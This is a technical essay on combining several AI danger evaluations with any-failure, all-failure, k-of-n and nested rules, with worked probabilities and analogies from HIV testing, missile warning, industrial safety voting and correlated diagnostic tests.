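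This is probably even more true of AI evaluations. A rerun changes the model's random choices but usually keeps the same questions, prompts, grader and threshold. A harmless model that failed because the questions were a poor stand-in for a real attack will probably fail again. A dangerous model whose ability is well past the threshold will fail again too. The models that change verdict are mostly those that score near the threshold, where the result of a rerun is close to chance. The team would do better to average the scores from all the runs and compare the average with the threshold, since this uses the first result as well as the second.

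Reruns lower sensitivity less in a suite that otherwise follows the any-failure rule. Suppose a developer has five independent tests of one danger, reruns each failed test once, and halts if the model fails any test twice. Each test then has a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.99. The suite catches 99.4% of dangerous models and halts 4.9% of safe ones, compared with 99.97% and 41% without reruns. This is a good tradeoff if the reruns are independent, but the benefit is smaller if they behave like the stool test. It is a bad tradeoff if each test covers a different danger, because a model with only one of the dangers then has about a 35% chance of release instead of 13%.

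### Three positive tests for HIV

Confirmatory testing is standard where a false alarm is very harmful. A false diagnosis of HIV can put a healthy person on antiretroviral drugs for life. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore recommends that health services diagnose HIV only after three consecutive positive results from three different tests. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) gives the reasoning, and its *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) keep the three-test strategy.

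The number of tests WHO asks for has risen as infections have become rarer among the people tested. Until 2019, it recommended two positive results in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV, and three elsewhere. It wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. In most testing programmes, fewer than 5% of the people tested now turn out to have HIV, and two tests no longer meet that standard. WHO gives modelled results for 100,000 people, of whom 1% are infected:

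| | Two positives needed | Three positives needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False diagnoses of HIV | 47.4 | 0.95 |
| Infected people told they are negative | 10 | 12 |
| Inconclusive results | 40.7 | 87.4 |
| Share of positive diagnoses that are correct | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $365,198 | $366,830 |

The third test removes 98% of the false diagnoses, and it adds less than half a percent to the cost because only about 1,000 people reach it. The model is consistent with survey data from Nigeria, where 1.4% of people had HIV and 94% of the positive diagnoses from two tests were correct. Even so, *Country adoption of WHO 2019 guidance on HIV testing strategies and algorithms* found that 41% of 34 low-prevalence countries in WHO's African region still relied on two tests.

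HIV programmes can use the all-failure rule because their tests are so sensitive. WHO requires each rapid test to have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%, according to *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays*. Under the all-failure rule, three independent tests with a sensitivity of 99% would detect 97% of infections, while three independent danger evaluations with a sensitivity of 80% would detect 51% of dangerous models.

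The programmes also don't treat every unconfirmed positive as negative. People with inconclusive results return after 14 days and repeat the whole sequence, which gives the tests another chance to find an infection they missed. WHO recommends that a different health worker, ideally at a different site, retest the patient before treatment starts, because clinics sometimes mix up samples or misread results. An AI developer could copy both practices by holding a model with discordant results until someone investigates them, and by asking a separate team to repeat any evaluation that would lead to a halt.

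Some HIV testing programmes have used a third test as a tiebreaker when the first is positive and the second negative, which amounts to requiring two positives out of three. WHO advises against it. In one study, 123 of 129 false diagnoses came from tiebreakers. Tiebreakers produce these errors because, if the tests only just meet WHO's standard and 1% of people are infected, someone with a positive, a negative and another positive has only about a 20% chance of having HIV. However, *Performance of national HIV testing algorithms* compared results from 14 national surveys and found that positive diagnoses in people aged 15 and over were about equally reliable with and without a tiebreaker, although only 60% of the tiebreaker diagnoses were correct.

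WHO also tells countries to choose three tests that share as few false reactions as possible, since a substance in the blood that triggers all three would lead to a false diagnosis. For this purpose, *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests* tested eight products in Cameroon on about 100 HIV-negative samples. Four products gave no false positives, and the worst gave four.

### Two kinds of sensor for a missile warning

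A false warning of a nuclear attack could do far more harm than a false diagnosis, because a president might launch missiles in response. The United States military therefore requires two different sources of information to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory strike, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes. The military calls this "dual phenomenology", and the two sources are mainly ground-based radar and satellites that detect infrared radiation.

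Confirmation is more reliable when the sensors use different physical principles. An infrared satellite can mistake sun glare for the heat of a launch, and a second one might make the same mistake, but glare should not produce a radar track of an object heading for North America. The equivalent for an AI model would be to confirm a failed benchmark with a human trial instead of a second benchmark.

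The military applies this standard only to some missiles. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly redacted US Strategic Command instruction from 2011 that may since have been replaced. For attacks on North America, the instruction requires accurate and unambiguous warnings. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a war zone, it puts the fastest possible report first, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". These missiles arrive quickly and the warnings mainly help troops protect themselves, so a late warning may get people killed, while a false alarm does little harm. Both warning systems use the same infrared satellites, and Hayes reads the difference as a deliberate policy choice about which error to tolerate.

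## Requiring k failures out of n

A developer who wants several concordant failures before halting has to decide how many are enough, which means choosing k in a k-of-n rule. If the evaluations are conditionally independent and all have the same error rates, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

- Combined Se = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × Seʲ × (1 − Se)ⁿ⁻ʲ
- Combined Sp = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × (1 − Sp)ʲ × Spⁿ⁻ʲ

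Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests the model fails. For example, there are 10 ways to fail exactly three tests out of five, so a dangerous model does so with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205. For the five tests of the running example, with 100 dangerous models among 10,000:

| Failures needed (k) | Combined Se | Combined Sp | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted | Share of halted models that are dangerous |
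| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.590 | 0.03 | 4,054 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.7 | 806 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.991 | 5.8 | 85 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.9995 | 26 | 4.6 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.99999 | 67 | 0.1 | 99.7% |

Halting at two or three failures gives higher sensitivity and specificity than a single test (0.80 and 0.90). The two extreme rules cannot improve both, because adding tests can only lower specificity under the any-failure rule and sensitivity under the all-failure rule.

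Raising k from 1 to 2 releases about 5,000 more safe models for each extra dangerous one. Raising it from 2 to 3 releases about 140, and from 3 to 4 about four. Few developers would object to raising k to 2, but the choice between 2 and 3 depends on how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with holding back a safe one.

### Why the middle rules work

A k-of-n rule pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. With 2-of-5, a halt is more likely than with one test if the model has more than about a 13% chance of failing each test, and less likely if the chance is lower. In the running example, the chance of a halt rises from 80% to 99.3% for a dangerous model and falls from 10% to 8.1% for a safe one. This threshold is 50% for 3-of-5 and 87% for 4-of-5, which is why 4-of-5 loses sensitivity for the dangerous model, whose chance of failing each test is 80%. Böttcher and colleagues connect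 this kind of aggregation to the work of von Neumann, Moore and Shannon on building reliable computers from unreliable parts.

The rule improves on a single test only if the fraction of failures it requires falls between the tests' false positive rate and their sensitivity. Danger evaluations may not meet this condition because they may elicit abilities poorly. A majority vote among tests that usually miss dangerous models catches fewer of them than a single test would. If each test caught only 40% of dangerous models, a 3-of-5 rule would catch 32%, while a 2-of-5 rule would catch 66%.

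The effect of k is easiest to see with an idea from the design of emergency shutdown systems. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a k-of-n system tolerates n − k components that fail to respond to a real hazard and k − 1 that respond when there is none. These numbers add up to n − 1, so with five evaluations, k divides a total tolerance of four errors between misses and false alarms. The any-failure rule tolerates four misses and no false alarms, 2-of-5 tolerates three misses and one false alarm, and 3-of-5 tolerates two of each.

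The number of failures is also more informative than the verdict. In the running example, failing a test instead of passing it multiplies the odds of danger by 36 (a likelihood ratio of 8 in place of 0.22). Starting from a 1% prior, a model that fails exactly one test out of five has a 0.02% chance of being dangerous, well below the prior. Two failures give 0.7%, three give 20% and four give 90%. So if the tests are independent and equally good, one failure among four clean results is reassuring, yet the any-failure rule still halts the model. Halting it makes sense only if the tests are not equally good or not independent.

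Under a majority rule, adding tests improves both sensitivity and specificity, provided that the errors stay independent. Combined sensitivity and specificity are 0.896 and 0.972 for 2-of-3, 0.942 and 0.991 for 3-of-5, and 0.980 and 0.999 for 5-of-9. If k stays at three while the suite grows, the rule becomes more like an any-failure rule, and the specificity of 3-of-15 is only 0.82. However, a majority rule can be weakened by padding the suite with easy tests, as described earlier, while a fixed count can't. The developer can avoid both problems by fixing the list of tests and the value of k together, before anyone sees a result.

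### Stopping early and breaking ties

Böttcher and Felder note that under a majority rule with three tests, the third is needed only if the first two disagree. They therefore put the most expensive or harmful test last. In their example of screening for bowel cancer, a colonoscopy follows two stool tests.

A developer could do the same with two automated benchmarks and a trial with human participants. Suppose again that the trial costs 100 times as much as a benchmark and that all three have the running example's error rates. At a 1% prior, the benchmarks disagree on about 18% of models, so the average cost is about 20 units per model, compared with 11.7 for one benchmark followed by a confirmatory trial. The developer catches 90% of dangerous models instead of 64%, but also halts 2.8% of safe ones instead of 1%.

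WHO advises against this tiebreaker for HIV, and a positive result reached by tiebreak is weak evidence here too. A model halted after a tiebreak has a 13% chance of being dangerous, compared with 39% for one that fails both benchmarks. But a developer willing to halt with much less certainty than WHO requires has less reason to avoid tiebreakers.

Early stopping saves less in larger suites. With five tests, the 3-of-5 rule takes an average of 3.3 runs per model. The 2-of-5 rule takes 4.2, slightly more than the any-failure rule, because a safe model must pass four tests before the developer can stop testing.

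### When the tests differ in quality

Counting failures weights every test equally, which wastes information if one test is much better than the others. Böttcher and colleagues describe an algorithm for finding the best rules for any set of independent tests. It lists every pattern of results and every possible rule (eight patterns and 256 rules for three tests). It then calculates each rule's sensitivity and false positive rate, and keeps the rules on the frontier, where no other rule or mixture of rules catches more cases at the same false positive rate.

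They apply it to the three rapid Covid tests mentioned earlier. Call them A (Abbott, 74.8% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity), B (Innova, 68.1% and 99.0%) and C (Siemens, 68.7% and 100%). Four useful rules are on the frontier. It is easiest to see where they come from by sorting the patterns by likelihood ratio and adding them to the positive list one at a time, starting with the strongest evidence of infection:

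| Pattern added to the positive list | Share of infected people with it | Share of uninfected people with it | Resulting rule | Se | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any pattern with C positive | 68.7% | 0% | C | 68.7% | 0% |
| Only A and B positive | 15.9% | 0.003% | (A and B) or C | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Only A positive | 7.5% | 0.3% | A or C | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Only B positive | 5.4% | 1.0% | A or B or C | 97.5% | 1.3% |

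The sorting shortcut gives the same four rules as checking all 256, and it is more useful for larger suites, where possible rules far outnumber patterns. It also explains why counting failures is efficient when the tests are equally good, since more failures then always mean a higher likelihood ratio.

With these three tests, a 2-of-3 rule is not efficient. It has the same 0.003% false positive rate as "(A and B) or C" but catches fewer infections (79.1%), because it misses the 5.5% of infected people who test positive only on C. It classifies them as negative based on the two weaker tests, even though C has no false positives on these figures.

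But these figures are estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for C's specificity runs from 98% to 100%. If the true value were 98%, a positive on C alone would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, and the 2-of-3 rule would be on the frontier. The rule "(A and B) or C", which is efficient under the original estimates, would catch 84.6% of infections with 2% false positives. "A or (B and C)" would be better on both measures, catching 86.6% with 0.3% false positives. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that methods for choosing an optimal combination tend to ignore this sampling variability. Developers will usually know much less about the error rates of a danger evaluation than these manufacturers know about the error rates of their tests, so a finely tuned rule could easily do worse than a simple count.

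Counting failures can also work when the tests differ moderately in quality. Suppose two benchmarks from the running example are combined with a better human trial, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. Failing both benchmarks but passing the trial has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and failing only the trial has a ratio of 2.3. Any two failures are therefore stronger evidence than any one, so 2-of-3 is efficient. If the trial's specificity were 0.99, failing only the trial would be stronger evidence than failing only the two benchmarks (4.7 against 3.2), and counting would rank these results in the wrong order. In Böttcher and Felder's bowel cancer example, the tests' sensitivities range from 0.73 to 0.93 and their specificities from 0.80 to 0.96. By the formula, a majority vote still has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 (they report 0.98), both higher than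 those of any single test.

The outvoting problem arises in regulatory toxicology, which now uses laboratory assays instead of animals to test whether a chemical causes skin allergies. *A proposed evaluation of new approach methodologies for dermal toxicity assessment of botanicals* describes the three assays, which cover successive steps in one biological process: the chemical reacts with skin proteins, then activates skin cells, then immune cells. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes a "2 out of 3" rule. *Application of Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitization to Agrochemical Products* explains that laboratories can run the assays in any order and need two matching results for a verdict. According to *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*, the approach is attractive partly because a fixed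 procedure removes expert judgement from the prediction.

The rule can miss weak allergens. *Use of in vitro methods combined with in silico analysis* compared the rule with two other fixed procedures and found 67 negative results that conflicted with those of the others. Often, the chemical reacted strongly with proteins but tested negative in both cell assays. One of those assays had low sensitivity, partly because the laboratory had tested only a limited range of concentrations. Similarly, the rule would miss an AI ability if two badly prompted evaluations failed to elicit it and only the third succeeded.

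### Voting in industrial safety systems

Chemical plants have used k-of-n rules for decades, under the name of voting. Sensors watch for a hazard such as high pressure, and the safety system shuts the plant down (a "trip") when enough of them call for it. A missed trip can cause an explosion, and a spurious trip stops production for nothing. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy's note on safety instrumented systems, gives illustrative figures for the common arrangements:

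| Arrangement | Equivalent rule | Chance of not tripping when needed | Rate of spurious trips, relative to one sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-out-of-1 | single test | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1-out-of-2 | any-failure | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2-out-of-2 | all-failure | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| 2-out-of-3 | majority | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

The 2-out-of-3 arrangement misses three times as many hazards as 1-out-of-2 and trips spuriously three times as often as 2-out-of-2, but it is far better than a single sensor on both measures. Kenexis says it is the most complex and costly of the four arrangements, but is popular where the plant needs a high level of safety and can't tolerate the spurious trips of 1-out-of-2.

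Danger evaluations don't improve nearly as much from voting. In the running example, 2-of-3 cuts false alarms from 10% to 2.8%, a factor of less than four. The reason is partly that sensors start out more reliable, and partly that plants repair them. A spurious trip under 2-out-of-3 requires two sensors to be faulty at the same time. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate for independent faults as 6λ²T, where λ is the rate of spurious faults in one sensor and T is the average repair time. If Kenexis's rates are per hour, they match this formula with a repair time of three days. Nobody routinely repairs an evaluation between one model and the next, so a misleading set of questions can go on misleading for years. (Ye's full formula also has a term for faults that hit several sensors at once, which Kenexis's figures appear to leave out.)

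The engineers' reasons for caring about false alarms do apply to AI evaluations. IEC 61511, an international standard for these systems, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function. Ye explains that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the safety function, temporarily or permanently. Each trip also requires people to investigate and restart the plant, which creates more chances for error. A developer whose suite halts 41% of safe models would be similarly tempted to explain failures away. Stating the suite's highest acceptable false alarm rate alongside its required sensitivity would at least make the problem visible before the developer began dismissing failures.

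Some systems require the votes to come from different groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor with four sensors in two channels, which shuts down only when at least one sensor in each channel has tripped or failed. Applied to four tests from the running example, this rule has a sensitivity of 0.922 and a specificity of 0.964, which falls between 2-of-4 (0.973 and 0.948) and 3-of-4 (0.819 and 0.996). It has no advantage over those rules when errors are independent, but it could be useful when tests of the same type tend to make the same mistakes. For example, it could require one failed benchmark and one failed human trial.

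### Concordance across different dangers

All of these rules combine several tests of a single question. The skin assays could be combined this way because they all gave evidence about whether a chemical causes allergies. Suppose instead that a developer has one biological, one cyber and one manipulation evaluation, and halts a model only if it fails at least two.

A model that is dangerous only in cyber fails the cyber test 80% of the time. The other two tests should pass it, but at least one gives a false alarm 19% of the time, and both do 1% of the time. The developer halts the model only if it fails at least two tests, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.154, or about 15%, compared with 80% if the developer relied on the cyber test alone.

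Higher specificity makes this worse. If each test had a specificity of 0.99, the rule would catch the cyber-dangerous model only 1.6% of the time, and with perfect specificity it would never catch it. The rule works reasonably well only for models dangerous in several areas, catching 67% of those dangerous in two and 90% of those dangerous in all three.

A developer might not notice the mistake, because a rule that requires corroboration and halts only 2.8% of safe models looks sensible.

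### Nested rules

The solution is to use a k-of-n rule within each danger and the any-failure rule across dangers. The developer concludes that the model has a danger if it fails at least k of the n tests for that danger, and halts if the model has any of the dangers.

Suppose there are three areas with five tests each, and the developer halts only if a model fails at least three tests in the same area. A safe model passes each area with probability 0.991 and all three with probability 0.991³, or 0.975. Halting on any failure among the fifteen tests would clear only 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of safe models. It would, however, catch nearly every model that is dangerous in one area, while the three-failure rule catches 94%.

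Counting failures across the whole suite does worse, even with a well-chosen k:

| Rule for fifteen tests in three areas | Chance of halting a model dangerous in one area | Chance of clearing a safe model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any failure | 0.9999 | 0.21 |
| At least 4 of 15 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| At least 5 of 15 | 0.65 | 0.987 |
| At least 3 of 5 in any area | 0.94 | 0.975 |

The nested rule beats 4-of-15 on both measures because it uses the fact that a dangerous model's failures tend to cluster in one area. Three failures in cyber are strong evidence of a cyber danger, while three failures spread across three areas look more like false alarms.

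False alarms still accumulate as the developer adds areas, but slowly. With ten areas of five tests each, the nested rule clears 92% of safe models. Areas with few tests cause more false alarms. If one of the three areas has only a single test, one failure on it has to flag the area, and the share of safe models cleared drops from 97.5% to 88%. Adding tests to that area would be better than letting results from the other areas override it.

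Nuclear reactors use the same structure. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two proposed reactors in Texas, specifies an emergency shutdown when "any one or more" of a list of conditions occurs. Each condition usually has its own four sensor channels. For example, a turbine valve closing triggers a shutdown only if at least two of its four channels detect it.

The reactor design also allows for part of the system being out of service. Operators can bypass one of the four divisions of the shutdown logic, and the remaining three then vote 2-out-of-3. An interlock prevents them from bypassing another division at the same time. A danger evaluation can also drop out, for example because a bug invalidates its result. If the developer loses one test of five and still requires three failures, sensitivity within that area falls from 0.942 to 0.819. Requiring only two failures raises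 sensitivity to 0.973, but specificity is then 0.948, compared with 0.991 for three failures out of five. If the developer hasn't decided beforehand which requirement applies and how many tests can drop out before the area needs retesting, it could invalidate a result to get a model released.

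## When evaluations err together

The formulas so far assume that evaluations err independently, but real tests seldom do. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter on medical diagnosis, call departures from independence "probably the rule rather than the exception". They give three causes. Two tests may measure the same thing. Patients may differ in how severe their disease is, so that every test misses the mild cases. And some people without the disease may have a similar condition that makes several tests positive at once. Each cause has a counterpart in AI evaluations.

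### Adding covariance to the formulas

Covariance measures how far two tests depart from independence. Among dangerous models, call it c₊. It is the probability that a dangerous model fails both tests, minus the Se₁ × Se₂ that independence would predict. Among safe models, c₋ is the probability of passing both tests, minus Sp₁ × Sp₂. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal infection in sheep, give the corrected formulas for two tests:

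- Any-failure Se = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − c₊
- Any-failure Sp = Sp₁ × Sp₂ + c₋
- All-failure Se = Se₁ × Se₂ + c₊
- All-failure Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) − c₋

The same c₊ appears in both sensitivity formulas because each test's sensitivity is fixed. If dangerous models fail both tests more often than expected, they must also pass both more often than expected, and the any-failure rule releases the ones that pass both.

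The correlation between two tests is their covariance rescaled so that 1 means they always agree. In the running example, a correlation of 1 corresponds to a covariance of 0.16 among dangerous models and 0.09 among safe ones. If the correlation is the same in both groups, the two rules perform as follows:

| Correlation | Any-failure Se | Any-failure Sp | All-failure Se | All-failure Sp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
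| 0 | 0.96 | 0.810 | 0.64 | 0.990 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.833 | 0.68 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.855 | 0.72 | 0.945 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.878 | 0.76 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.900 |

The two sensitivities in each row add up to 1.60, the sum of the tests' own sensitivities, so the all-failure rule gains whatever sensitivity the any-failure rule loses. At a correlation of 1, both rules give the same result as running one test.

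Each rule therefore loses some of the advantage that people choose it for. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) makes this point about veterinary tests. Among 10,000 models, with a 1% prior of danger and a correlation of 0.5 between the evaluations' errors, the any-failure rule releases 12 dangerous models, compared with 4 if the errors were independent. The all-failure rule halts 545 safe models instead of 99, and 12% of the models it halts are dangerous, down from 39% under independence.

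Covariance can also be negative, which helps both rules. Böttcher and colleagues mention PCR and antibody tests for Covid. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the virus may have cleared, so each test tends to catch infections that the other misses. A developer using the any-failure rule should look for pairs like this, such as a test of what a model knows and a test of what it can do with software tools.

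### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

A developer who knows each test's error rates but not how the tests depend on each other can still put limits on the combined rates. These are the Boole–Fréchet limits, which Böttcher and colleagues give for any number of tests. Under the any-failure rule, sensitivity is at least that of the most sensitive test and at most the sum of all the sensitivities (or 1, if the sum is larger). Under the all-failure rule, it is at most that of the least sensitive test and at least the sum of the sensitivities minus n − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). The limits for specificity are the same with the two rules swapped. For the running example:

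| Rule | Se, two tests | Sp, two tests | Se, five tests | Sp, five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-failure | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| All-failure | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Two tests that each miss 20% of dangerous models have an any-failure sensitivity of 1.00 if they miss no model in common. All-failure sensitivity is then 0.60, its lowest possible value. If both tests miss the same models, both rules have a sensitivity of 0.80.

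For a majority vote among five such tests, Böttcher and colleagues' limits allow any sensitivity from 0 to 1. Counting failures gives narrower limits. A dangerous model fails four tests on average, and the 3-of-5 rule does worst when two-thirds of dangerous models fail all five tests and the other third fail exactly two, which gives a sensitivity of 0.67. Similar reasoning puts its specificity at 0.83 or more. A majority vote can therefore do worse than a single test on both measures, but only if the errors follow an unusual pattern.

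### What measured dependence looks like

The documentation for epiR, a statistics package for epidemiologists, works through a case in which researchers had measured the covariance. epiR's *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel* uses two tests for infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease of farmed fish. The first is an antibody test with a sensitivity of 0.784 and a specificity of 0.951. The second is a PCR test with a sensitivity of 0.926 and a specificity of 0.979. The results were:

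| | Both positive | PCR only | Antibody test only | Both negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | 134 | 29 | 4 | 9 | 176 |
| Healthy | 0 | 12 | 28 | 534 | 574 |

Among the diseased, 134 of 176 (0.761) tested positive on both tests. If the results were independent within this group, the proportion would be 0.784 × 0.926 = 0.726, so the covariance c₊ is 0.035. Among the healthy, the covariance c₋ is −0.001. If a positive result on either test counts as positive, the combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.216 × 0.074 − 0.035 = 0.949, and the specificity is 0.951 × 0.979 − 0.001 = 0.930.

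The covariance of 0.035, which the documentation calls small, matters a good deal to someone trying not to miss cases. If the tests erred independently, both would miss about three of the 176 diseased fish, but both missed nine. The antibody test finds 78% of diseased fish overall, but it found only four of the 13 that the PCR test missed, or 31%. A developer who judged a second evaluation by its overall sensitivity would likewise overestimate how much it adds to the first.

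Correlation can be much stronger when two tests measure closely related things. Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, compared two thyroid hormone measurements in 112 people with an underactive thyroid and 441 healthy people. The correlation was 0.81 among the patients and 0.28 among the healthy people. Counting a person as positive if either test was positive caught 82.6% of patients, compared with the 92.4% expected if the tests were independent. Requiring both tests to be positive caught 61.7%, compared with an expected 51.6%. Chiecchio and colleagues suggest that patients' results vary together because the disease worsens and recedes, while healthy people differ in less systematic ways.

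The weaker correlation among healthy people still raised the false positive rate. Requiring both positives should have wrongly flagged 0.2% of healthy people, but it flagged 1.4%, or about six people instead of one. With 81 healthy people for every patient, close to the 1% prior of the running example, the share of positive diagnoses that are correct falls from 73.5% to 35.1%. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few people, but a small absolute error in specificity can halve the chance that a confirmed positive is correct. Chiecchio and colleagues' mathematical model, which used the average correlation among healthy people, missed part of the effect, perhaps because that average does not describe the extreme readings that cause false positives. A developer could have the same problem, since the safe models most likely to be wrongly flagged are the unusual ones that score near the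 danger threshold.

In the prenatal screening data that Newman and Kohn discuss, two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome were most strongly dependent among unaffected fetuses. The signs have likelihood ratios of 7.0 and 27.8, which would give 194 for the pair if they were independent, but the measured ratio was 68.8. Both signs appeared in 36 of 5,223 fetuses without the syndrome, about three times as many as independence predicts. Newman and Kohn attribute this to slow development in some normal fetuses, which produces both signs.

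Shared false alarms are an advantage for a rule that acts on any positive. In epiR's example of three tests for *Brucella* infection in dogs, the combined specificity is 0.741 if the tests are independent and 0.873 with the measured dependence. The dependence about halves the number of healthy dogs flagged.

Using the same test twice may add no sensitivity. In the Oxford study of repeated stool tests, Fanshawe and colleagues calculate that counting either positive would have raised sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99 if the two tests erred independently. It stayed at 0.90 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and the repeat flagged 48 more people without cancer. The study had only ten cancers, so the true gain could be larger than zero. Böttcher and colleagues have more data, from 36 pairs of Covid antibody tests of different brands. Infected people tested positive on both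 tests 1.42 times as often as independence predicts. For two tests that each catch 60% of infections, that factor lowers the sensitivity of the any-failure rule from 0.84 to about 0.69.

### A common cause puts a ceiling on sensitivity

Suppose a fraction q of dangerous models passes every test for a reason common to all the tests. The any-failure rule can never catch more than 1 − q of dangerous models, however many tests the developer adds. If q is 0.10 and each test's overall sensitivity is still 0.80, each test catches 89% of the remaining dangerous models. Two tests catch 88.9% of all dangerous models, five catch 89.998%, and twenty still catch less than 90%. If the tests' errors were independent, five tests would catch 99.97%.

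The ceiling makes passing all five tests weaker evidence that a model is safe. At a 30% prior, a model that passes all five has a 0.02% chance of being dangerous if the tests are independent. If q is 0.10 and errors on safe models remain independent, the chance is about 7%.

Reliability engineers use a similar calculation, called the beta-factor model, for equipment with backup components. They assume that a fraction β of each component's faults comes from a cause that disables all the components together, such as a bad calibration or a power cut. In the industrial figures quoted earlier, one sensor fails to trip the plant 3.3% of the time, and a pair in the 1-out-of-2 arrangement fails 0.14% of the time if faults are independent. If 5% of faults are shared, the shared part contributes 0.05 × 3.3% = 0.17%, and the pair fails about 0.3% of the time. Adding a third or fourth sensor doesn't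 reduce the shared part. In the evaluation example, where 20% of dangerous models escape each test and half of those escape all of them, β is 0.5.

A shared cause that weakens tests without disabling them does not produce a ceiling, so adding more tests still helps. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) analyses a hidden yes-or-no factor that changes the sensitivity of two tests, and finds that the covariance depends on the product of the two changes. If a fraction q of dangerous models has the factor, and it lowers the tests' sensitivities by d₁ and d₂, then the covariance is c₊ = q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂. The covariance is largest when the factor has a very strong effect on both tests.

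Poor elicitation could plausibly weaken many tests at once, because evaluators often reuse the same prompting style, software tools and time limits across a suite. Suppose these suit most models but fit one dangerous model in five badly, so that each test has only a 40% chance of catching it. Each test has a 90% chance of catching any other dangerous model, which keeps average sensitivity at 0.80. The covariance between tests is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, a correlation of 0.25. The any-failure rule then catches 92% of dangerous models with two tests, 98.4% with five and almost all of them with twenty. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) simulates correlated tests by letting each test sometimes copy a shared random draw. If each test copies it half the time, this method gives exactly these figures.

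A correlation of 0.25 would also result if about 6% of dangerous models passed every test. In that case, the any-failure rule would catch no more than about 94% of dangerous models, whether the suite had five tests or twenty. A developer therefore can't tell from pairwise correlations whether more tests are worth running, because that depends on whether some dangerous models have no chance of being caught.

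A single failure out of five tests is also more worrying when the tests are dependent. In the poor-elicitation example, a dangerous model is about eight times as likely to fail exactly one test as it would be under independence. With a 1% prior, a model that fails exactly one test still has only a 0.16% chance of being dangerous. With a 30% prior, the chance is 6%, compared with 0.8% under independence, and many developers would want to investigate a 6% risk.

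### General capability and correlated benchmarks

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in many measurements. One dimension, which it calls general capability, accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker one mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the others, because the Claude models do well on agentic tasks and less well on vision and advanced mathematics.

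These correlations are across all models, but the formulas use the correlation among dangerous models and the correlation among safe ones. Both of those can be zero when the correlation across all models is high, so these figures don't show that danger evaluations are strongly dependent within either group. If 30% of models are dangerous, two conditionally independent tests from the running example have a correlation of 0.48 across all models, because dangerous models tend to fail both and safe ones to pass both. If 1% are dangerous, the same tests have a correlation of 0.05. Salinas and Stanford stress that neither conditional independence nor ordinary independence implies the other.

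Pooling models from different years inflates the correlations further. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, since the newer one is better at nearly everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separated models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the main dimension explained 92% of the variation and the average correlation was 0.90. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, after developers began to train models specifically for reasoning, it explained 64% and the average correlation was 0.43. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that studies have found one, two or three dimensions, and attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the models and benchmarks they included.

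General capability probably does cause some conditional dependence. Dangerous models only just past the danger threshold are more likely to go undetected by every test than those far past it, which is Newman and Kohn's point about severity. Among safe models, the effect is likely to be larger when the tests measure only proxies for the real danger. For example, five written biology tests may all wrongly flag a very knowledgeable model that cannot guide someone through laboratory work.

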